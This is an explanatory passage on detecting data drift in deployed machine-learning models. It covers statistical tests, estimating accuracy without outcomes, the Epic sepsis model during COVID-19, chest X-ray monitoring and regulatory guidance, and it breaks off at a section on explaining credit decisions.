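Signatures and training records cover the data a model was trained on. Once the hiring company starts using its model, it also has to watch for drift. A drift detector compares recent data with a reference set, usually from training or from a period when the model worked well, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

### Altered digits and photographs

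In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared drift detectors, and later studies still cite the comparison. They altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They added noise, rotated and enlarged images, removed images of one class, and included images designed to fool a classifier. Many of the alterations came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. Each detector then received between 10 and 10,000 images and tested whether they differed from the originals.

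A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so most of the detectors first reduced each image to a short list. One approach used the ten probabilities that an ordinary image classifier produces, one for each class. Another trained a new classifier to tell old images from new ones, on the principle that it can do better than guessing only if they differ. The share of simulated shifts that each detector found was as follows:

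| Detector | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, tested one by one | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, tested one by one | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Compressed images, tested jointly | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method is also convenient because it uses class probabilities, which a company that runs a classifier already has. But detection rates varied widely between shifts, which the averages don't show. With 10,000 images, the best detector found the strongest rotations every time and the weakest noise 10% of the time. With 1,000 images, it found 84% of shifts that affected every image but 54% of those that affected one image in ten.

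The detectors also found harmless shifts. MNIST's official training and test sets differ, partly because the sixes lean slightly to the right in one and not in the other. In another collection, the researchers used photographs of objects taken from one side as the reference and those taken from the other side as new data. The detectors correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

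Newer drift detection methods also need a lot of data. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained models on one set of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One model's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Detection generally improved as they compared 16, 32 and then 64 images at a time, though some methods did well even with 16. Judging each image separately worked badly, because to catch 95% of the images from the new source, the methods would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones.

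### How big a difference has to be

For each class probability, Rabanser and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares one feature at a time. Suppose 40% of last year's applicants had less than five years of experience, compared with 48% of this month's. The gap at five years is 0.08. The KS statistic is the largest such gap at any number of years. With n old records and m new ones, the test raises an alarm at significance level α if the statistic exceeds roughly

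√(ln(2/α) / 2) × √(1/n + 1/m)

At the 5% level, the first factor is 1.36. With 1,000 records on each side, the threshold is about 0.061, so a gap of 0.08 raises an alarm. With 100,000 on each side, the threshold is about 0.006, so a change of less than one percentage point is enough to raise an alarm. The alarm is correct, because the change is probably real, but few companies would want to retrain a model over it.

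du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give an example from credit scoring. The share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. (They treat the original 50% as exact, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004.) One of their alternatives is to measure how much the two distributions overlap, which here is 99.5%. A bank can then decide how much change matters, whatever the number of customers.

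Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI). They sort a feature into groups and compare each group's old share q with its new share p:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

If a feature goes from 50/50 to 60/40, the first group adds 0.1 × ln(1.2) = 0.018 to the PSI and the second adds −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, for a total of about 0.04. By the traditional rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. A feature that started at 50/50 would have to reach about 74/26 to score 0.25.

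These limits ignore the number of records, which matters a great deal in small batches. For small changes, ln(p/q) is close to (p − q)/q, so the PSI is close to Σ (p − q)²/q. That is the classical chi-squared statistic divided by the number of new records. If both samples vary by chance, the divisor is 1/(1/n + 1/m), as in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022). The average PSI when nothing has changed is therefore about

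(number of groups − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten groups, 50 new records and a very large reference set, chance alone brings the index to 0.18, close to the 0.2 limit.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms on a standard dataset about adults' incomes, with 14 features. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With a PSI limit of 0.2, the monitor raised alarms on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, on an average of 12.2 days with 150, and on 1.6 days with 200. Rare categories probably made this worse, because the formula gives infinity when a category is missing from a batch, unless the software substitutes a small number.

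### Many features at once

Testing features one at a time can miss a change in the relationship between them. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree and half have trade experience. Last year, everyone with a degree also had trade experience, but this year no one with a degree has it. Each feature is still split 50/50, so neither the KS test nor the PSI detects the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel, a formula that gives two identical records a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0. The calculation is:

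MMD² = average similarity among old records + average similarity among new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new

The two features are coded as zeros and ones, and the similarity between two records is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. Last year's applicants are (0,0) or (1,1), and this year's are (0,1) or (1,0). In both years, the average similarity between two random applicants from the same year is 0.568. The similarity between applicants from different years is always 0.368. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, whereas it would be zero if nothing had changed.

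To test whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the software mixes the old and new records, splits them at random, and recalculates the value, perhaps 100 times. Because this takes a lot of computing, Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 old records and 1,000 new ones, a comparison that already involves about two million pairs.

MMD also depends heavily on the kernel. Singh gradually raised the ages in the income data by up to 20 years. With default settings, MMD detected almost none of this, while the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. One likely reason is that changing one feature out of 14 has little effect on the distance between whole records.

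### False alarms from checking every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the hiring company tests 50 features every day, it should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day. If the features are independent, 92% of days will have at least one false alarm, and engineers will soon stop reading the alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 features, each test uses a level of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. The correction also makes the tests less sensitive. With 1,000 records in each sample, the KS threshold rises from 0.061 to 0.087, so the change in experience from 40% to 48% no longer raises an alarm.

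Singh's paper reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but its results tables show the same number with and without it. For the KS test, both versions raised alarms on well under one day in 30. Without any correction, 14 independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on about half of all days, so the software had probably applied a correction in both cases.

Correcting for the number of features still leaves a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, which adds up to about 18 days with false alarms a year. Dividing the significance level by 365 as well, to correct for the number of days, would raise the KS threshold to 0.116, and the company would have to decide in advance how long to monitor.

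Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running total of the evidence. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea as a bet. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and, before each new record, bets that the record will look strange compared with the reference data. If nothing has changed, the game is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the stake ever reaching c is at most 1/c. If the company sets the alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it monitors and however often it looks.

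Each new record gets a p-value between 0 and 1, which is low if the record is stranger than nearly all the old ones. One of the betting rules bets on strange records by multiplying the stake by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the stake by 1.48, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Eight records in a row with a p-value of 0.02 would raise the stake from 1 to 23 and trigger the alarm.

An ordinary test based on betting responds to any change in the data, including a harmless one. When the mix of inputs changes mildly, WATCH reweights the reference records so that it compares each new record with a similar population. It raises an alarm if the model's errors are still unexpectedly large. With reweighting, the guarantee also depends on accurate weights, which are difficult to obtain in practice.

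### Monitors that use outcomes and monitors that don't

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested several monitors on simulated streams of 20,000 records. In some streams, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. In others, only the inputs changed, and in the rest, nothing did. Four of the monitors (ADWIN, DDM, EDDM and Page–Hinkley) track the model's errors, so they need outcomes. D3 needs only inputs and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Oda also rebuilt WATCH and added a monitor of his own.

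| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Changes missed | Delay, in records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% in one type of stream | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | every change in the input–outcome relation | 1,000 |
| WATCH, rebuilt | 20% | 60% in one type of stream | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

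D3's result confirms that monitoring inputs alone isn't enough to detect concept shift. Oda made Page–Hinkley, an error-based monitor, less sensitive until it raised no false alarms, but it then missed every change in one type of stream.

Oda's monitor trains two classifiers to tell old records from new ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses the outcomes as well. If the outcomes make old and new records easier to tell apart, the relation between inputs and outcomes must have changed. The company can use this result to judge whether retraining is worthwhile. In one set of streams where the relation had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. Where only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled records and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

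These results are good, but they come from the inventor's own tests on simple simulated data, and zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The monitor also needs outcomes to detect changes in the input–outcome relation, so when labels arrived 1,000 records late, it detected those changes exactly 1,000 records later.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

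While it waits for outcomes, the company can try to estimate the model's accuracy from the probability that most classifiers give with each answer. If a model gives three answers with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, its expected accuracy on them is the average, about 77%. This works if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

Models often lose their calibration when the data change, which is when the company needs to estimate their performance. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10 images with simulated shifts, estimates of recall and precision from the model's raw confidence were off by 40.2 points on average. The best methods, which adjust the confidence for each class, were still off by 8.5 points, too much to detect a fall in accuracy of a few points.

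Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, recalibrate the model for the new population. For the hiring company, their method would work like this:

1. Train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones.
2. Use its output to weight the old applications, so that those resembling the new ones count for more.
3. Use the weighted old applications, whose outcomes are known, to learn how often the model is right at each confidence level.
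4. Apply these corrected confidence levels to the new applications and take the average.

The researchers tested the method on US census data, with 959 combinations of dataset and model and 36,557 batches of 2,000 records. It estimated accuracy and two other performance measures better than the earlier methods in the comparison. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software. In simulations from *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, though the ranking depended heavily on the case.

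All these methods need an assumption about what has changed. Białek and colleagues assume covariate shift, in which the same application should still get the same answer. A model trained on Freelancer.com proposals from before ChatGPT would have remained confident about tailored proposals after tailoring stopped predicting good ratings. Step 3 would have confirmed that confidence because it was justified in the old data.

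### Correcting made-up labels with a few real ones

That assumption is unnecessary when a small number of true labels are available. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label the new data and the true labels to correct its mistakes.

Suppose the second model labels 1,500 new applications, and by these labels the hiring model is wrong in 8% of cases. The company also knows the true outcome for another 100 applications. On these, the hiring model is wrong in 12% of cases, but only 9% by the second model's labels. Those labels understate the error rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 3 points = 11%. A poor second model makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and the method relies less on the second model if its labels have been uninformative.

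The monitor calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the original error rate plus its margin of error by more than a tolerance the company chooses. The limits are valid at all times, so the company can check as often as it likes.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. In an image test with slowly increasing noise, the true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. In a test of a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530.

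The made-up labels therefore shortened the delay by 20% in one case and 12% in the other, which is a useful but modest gain. The researchers had set a generous limit of 25% on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. A company that wanted a 5% limit would have to wait longer for an alarm.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch. If a model has had a 10% error rate for 1,000 steps and the rate then doubles, the average takes another 250 steps to reach 12%, even if the monitor receives every outcome. A model that has worked well for years could fail for a long time before its average error rate rose noticeably.

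The method assumes that the true labels come from a representative sample of all cases, but the hiring company has labels only for people it hired. It would have to hire a few applicants at random or accept that the monitor covers only the kind of applicant the model already scores highly.

### Reproducing a fault on old data

Even an accurate estimate of a model's performance isn't enough for the company to know what to repair. In the music-service example from Leest and colleagues, inactive customers and a failed table join can look alike in the data. Their method, counterfactual model testing, handles both cases by recreating current conditions on old records whose outcomes are known.

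If the software logs show that a join now fails for 30% of applications, the company blanks out the fields that the join supplies in 30% of its old applications. It then weights the old applications to match the current mix of applicants, using only features that the fault has not affected. Running the model on these altered records gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test with the join intact shows how much a repair would improve that performance.

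Leest and colleagues tested this on 15 real datasets with faults they had added themselves. For faults that caused missing data, the average errors in the estimated F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Data | Assuming no change | Assuming only the population changed | Assuming only the recording changed | Reproducing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
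| Music-service customers | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Loan defaults | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes was usually best, but for loan defaults it was slightly better to assume that nothing had changed.

In a simulated 12-week run of the music-service model, the size of a change was a poor guide to what needed repair. In week 6, a join with the customer profiles failed for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little. A less conspicuous error in how the system classified payment methods was doing more harm. In week 9, the test correctly identified a change in currency units as by far the most valuable repair. Without the weighting for the current population, it would have estimated that this repair made the model slightly worse.

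The method's estimates also missed the worst point of the run, in week 8, when performance dropped sharply and the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled. None of the added faults caused the drop. The researchers didn't establish the cause, but weighting old records can't reproduce a change in behaviour that the recorded features don't capture. The main experiments also assumed that the company had already identified every fault. The estimates were less accurate when four faults occurred together and the company knew about only some of them.

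### Does the speed of a change reveal an attacker?

The NSA rule of thumb, that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker, conflicts with the guidance's first example of drift. When a data feed switches from miles to kilometres, every distance in it rises by 61% overnight. If the hiring company used commuting distance as a feature, any of the tests above would raise an alarm within a day or so, and a security team following the rule would investigate the change as a suspected attack.

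Other harmless causes are just as sudden. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks the credit records of a whole population for marketing purposes. Every customer then has one more credit enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Failed joins and changed payment codes can also begin with a single software release.

The guidance says that an attack is "more likely" when change is abrupt. Whether that is true depends on how common each cause is, and the guidance gives no figures for this. Suppose that over several years a company has 50 abrupt changes from software updates and business decisions, and one from an attacker. Even if attackers always act abruptly, only one abrupt change in 51 is an attack.

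The other half of the rule is more dangerous, because it could lead a company to dismiss a slow attack as ordinary drift. Any detector must allow for chance variation, so a deliberate shift can stay below its threshold. Rabanser and colleagues state that their methods do not defend against worst-case attacks. The absence of alarms is therefore weak evidence that nobody is tampering with the data.

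Slow changes, whatever their cause, are easier to detect if the company keeps its reference data from launch. If the share of applicants with a certain qualification rises by one percentage point a month, comparing each month with the previous one gives a KS statistic of 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.061 for 1,000 records. After a year, comparing the latest month with the launch data gives 0.12, well above the threshold.

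To distinguish drift from an attack, the company has to look for the cause. If all distances have risen by a factor of 1.609, the units have almost certainly changed from miles to kilometres. If the alarm coincides with a new software version, an engineer can run the old version on the same applications and compare the results. If the change affects only applications from one recruitment agency, the provenance records should show when that agency's data began to differ and who signed it.

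## Monitoring models in hospitals

The COVID-19 pandemic tested many hospital models at once, because within weeks it changed who was in hospital and why. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

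### The 2021 validation

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, was 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

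With a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already treated most of the patients it caught, and only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The model therefore raised alerts in 38 hospitalisations for each case where it might have helped.

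Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute (IHPI), traces the gap between reported and measured accuracy to two definitions. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way gets credit for predicting sepsis that staff already suspect. The Michigan team therefore excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

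*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the original Epic sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

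### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses had reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, around each one's first case:

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
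|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column is harmless, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have risen to 14%. But alerts also rose by 43%, while hospitals had fewer patients and overstretched staff.

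It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic fundamentally changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. Their account is first-hand, because one of them chaired the Michigan committee that took the model out of use, but their letter gives no accuracy figures. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy either, but they point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

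The validation data also come from before the pandemic, so the model was already performing badly at Michigan when the alerts surged. A drift monitor that used 2019 as its reference period would have treated that performance as normal.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced a form of logistic regression with a model that combines many small decision trees, and it let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

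Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
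| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. The new one is better, but most of its alerts are still false. Staff who responded to every alert would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

The thresholds show why copying another hospital's settings is risky. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its cases. The last column matters because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour until there is one. If the model catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, it catches only about 42% of all cases there.

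### When treatment changes the outcome

A hospital can't check a model just by comparing its alerts with outcomes, because staff act on the alerts. Suppose a sound model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff treat all 100 early and prevent 20 cases. Only 20 alerts are then recorded as correct, so the model's measured precision falls from 40% to 20%.

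Retraining on these records would make things worse, because the new model would learn that patients like the 20 who escaped sepsis are at low risk and would give such patients lower scores. Staff would then treat fewer of them early. The outcomes on record are partly the result of the alerts. This differs from hiring, where the outcome is missing because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

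Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts them to do this for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient counts as a sepsis case and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They suggest the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

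Neither reason is conclusive. Diagnoses could have shifted towards patients with alerts without changing the overall rate. The comparison between versions is also slightly unfair, because both were running but only the new version's alerts reached staff. Any diagnoses that those alerts prompted would have favoured the new version, though the gap between the two is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

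The cleanest test is to run a model silently before launch, recording its scores without showing them to anyone. Finlayson and colleagues recommend considering this whenever a hospital introduces a model in a new clinical setting. After launch, withholding alerts from a random group of patients would give a fair comparison, but it is hard to justify if the alerts help. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not test both versions silently because they depended on both for care. A less drastic option is to compare patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be similar apart from the alert.

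If software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, the hospital has no radiologist's reading to check the software against. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the images the software has cleared. The sample has to be fairly large. If the software clears 10,000 images a year and radiologists find no mistakes in 500 of them, the true error rate could still be about 0.6%, or 60 patients a year.

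### Chest X-rays through the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested whether monitors would have detected the arrival of COVID-19, using 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. A model checked each image for 14 conditions, and separate software extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports.

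The researchers tracked the model's average AUC and compared it with three monitors that work without the right answers. One compressed each image into 512 numbers, one used the model's 14 outputs, and one combined the two. All three used maximum mean discrepancy, the test that compares whole records. For the pandemic, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one.

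The AUC hardly changed during the first wave, although radiologists could plainly see a difference. Previously uncommon patterns suddenly became common in the images, and patients with other illnesses stayed away. The combined monitor detected both the start and the end of the wave, but with a delay.

COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so a model could miss it completely and keep the same score. The model may have remained just as good at its original task, rather than failing unnoticed. Either way, the hospital would have wanted to know that its model was now processing images of a disease it had no label for.

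Averages also hid smaller changes. When the researchers increased the share of images from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions changed more. Tracking every condition separately would reveal more, but the results are noisy and someone has to read them all.

### How many images a monitor needs

To measure sensitivity, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample with patients from one group. Comparing two sets of 4,000 images, the combined monitor detected the change when 5% of the sample had been replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that such monitors may protect some groups less well than others.

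For men, it took 40%. If half the patients were men at first, their share had to reach 70% before the monitor reacted. With 500 images, the monitor never reacted.

A much simpler check, testing the recorded sex of patients, would have worked better here. With 4,000 records in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on that field detects a change of about three percentage points. Image monitors are useful for changes that nobody records, such as a new disease or a badly adjusted scanner, but they are a poor way to detect changes in patients' age or sex.

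The need for large samples also limits how quickly monitoring can raise an alarm. The Mississauga hospitals produced about 4,000 usable images a month. A clinic that takes 20 images a day would need more than six months to collect that many, and a sudden change could be over by then.

### Alarms without harm

A monitor can correctly detect a change that has no effect on a model's answers. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues showed this with two chest X-ray models in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026). A neural network turns an image into a long list of internal numbers and computes its answers from them. The researchers changed these numbers in ways that don't affect the answers. In all six tests, the outputs stayed identical to about 13 decimal places. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm every time, while a monitor of the outputs never did.

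They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. A very simple measure, the change in the average predicted probability, was the best guide to how much the models' probabilities had worsened. The monitors ranked differently on other measures of harm. Both models had failed the researchers' own minimum standard for accuracy before the experiment began, so the exact figures may not carry over to a good clinical model.

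Kore and colleagues found that monitoring outputs was nearly as sensitive as monitoring images and outputs together, so outputs are a sensible place for a hospital to start. They are easy to record, and a change in them affects what the staff see. However, a model can keep giving the same answers after the right ones have changed, so stable outputs do not prove that it is safe.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) connected an output monitor directly to retraining. The model predicted deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Some harmful shifts came from changes in laboratory routines. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test, which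 caused no detectable shift.

In a simulation on data from 2019 and 2020, retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or not at all. The reported AUC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model is hard to believe. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main patient groups, so if the retrained version did about as well, the unchanged one must have scored between 0.31 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The simulation also can't show what would happen once staff acted on the retrained model's predictions.

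### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for some changes to a device in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device together with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

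For a sepsis model, such a plan might allow yearly retraining on a hospital's own records if the new version detects at least as many cases as the current one in every age group on a fixed test set. The plan would not cover entirely new inputs needed during a pandemic, or specify when a hospital should stop using the current version.

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December 2025. Its questions included what triggers a closer evaluation, how people define and respond to a fall in performance, and how users' behaviour affects a device over time. The FDA states that the request is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy.

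Hospitals have to choose their own methods for monitoring models. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds that the FDA and European authorities stress ongoing monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. The EU's duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale also requires a plan but doesn't set a threshold for raising an alarm.

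### How monitoring stands in practice

In 2024, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI systems after introducing them, but most of these hospitals had no continuous drift detection, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that radiology departments often depend on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

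The difficulties are similar outside medicine. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service runs reliably |
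| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people |

Drift falls mainly under functionality, which is hard to monitor because true outcomes may arrive late, be too expensive to collect or never arrive. As a result, there is often nothing reliable to compare a model with. Participants also wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. One said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly, and another asked who could act on it. Participants also saw a gap in research on feedback between people and AI systems.

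The NIST report focuses on generative AI and collects opinions, so it can't show how common each problem is. The sepsis case still supports the report's point about authority. Michigan had no published threshold for too many alerts, but nurses complained and a committee had the authority to switch the model off.

### From an alarm to a decision

The first response to an alarm should usually be an investigation, because the same alarm can come from a broken data feed, a new blood test or a new disease. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that input drift should trigger a new evaluation of the model, depending on the timing and severity of the change. Finlayson and colleagues divide the work between frontline clinicians, who report odd results, and a governance committee, which tracks accuracy and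 changes to equipment and software. The following scheme builds on theirs:

| What the investigation finds | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A data feed has failed or changed format | Repair it and hide the affected scores until then | Head of clinical IT |
| Staff can't keep up with the alerts, cause unknown | Fall back to the earlier procedure at once | Senior clinician on duty |
| The disease has become more or less common, but the model still ranks patients well | Recalibrate the scores or move the threshold | Governance committee |
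| The link between symptoms and disease has changed for good | Retrain, then run the new version silently first | Committee and vendor |
| The alerts add little to what staff already notice | Withdraw the model | Committee |

The person on duty must be able to switch from the model to a fallback quickly, without waiting for the vendor's permission or a committee meeting. Staff also need to know how to use the fallback. A hospital that has relied on automatic alerts for years may need to retrain its nurses in the older screening rules, and it should practise the switch before an emergency.

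Retraining is slower and often the wrong choice in a crisis. In April 2020, hospitals had only a few weeks of COVID-19 records, and many of those patients' outcomes were still unknown. A model retrained on those records might also have performed worse on ordinary patients once the wave had passed.

The hospital should set its thresholds before anything goes wrong. For example, it could investigate whenever the share of patients with an alert reaches one and a half times its usual level. In the 24 hospitals, the usual level was 9%, so the threshold would have been 13.5%. The average share passed that threshold in the week beginning 14 days after the first case, about a week before Michigan switched its alerts off. A single hospital's figures fluctuate more than the average, so it might need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms.

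The hospital needs a separate rule for switching the alerts back on. The Michigan model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases in normal times, so the end of a surge does not show that the model works. The committee could first require it to run for a few months without showing alerts to staff, and count how many patients with sepsis it identified before the staff did.

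## Explaining a credit score

A bank can use monitoring to measure how well its model works on average, but a rejected applicant wants to know the reason for one decision. The leading EU case on what an applicant can demand is about a phone contract for €10 a month.

### The refused phone contract

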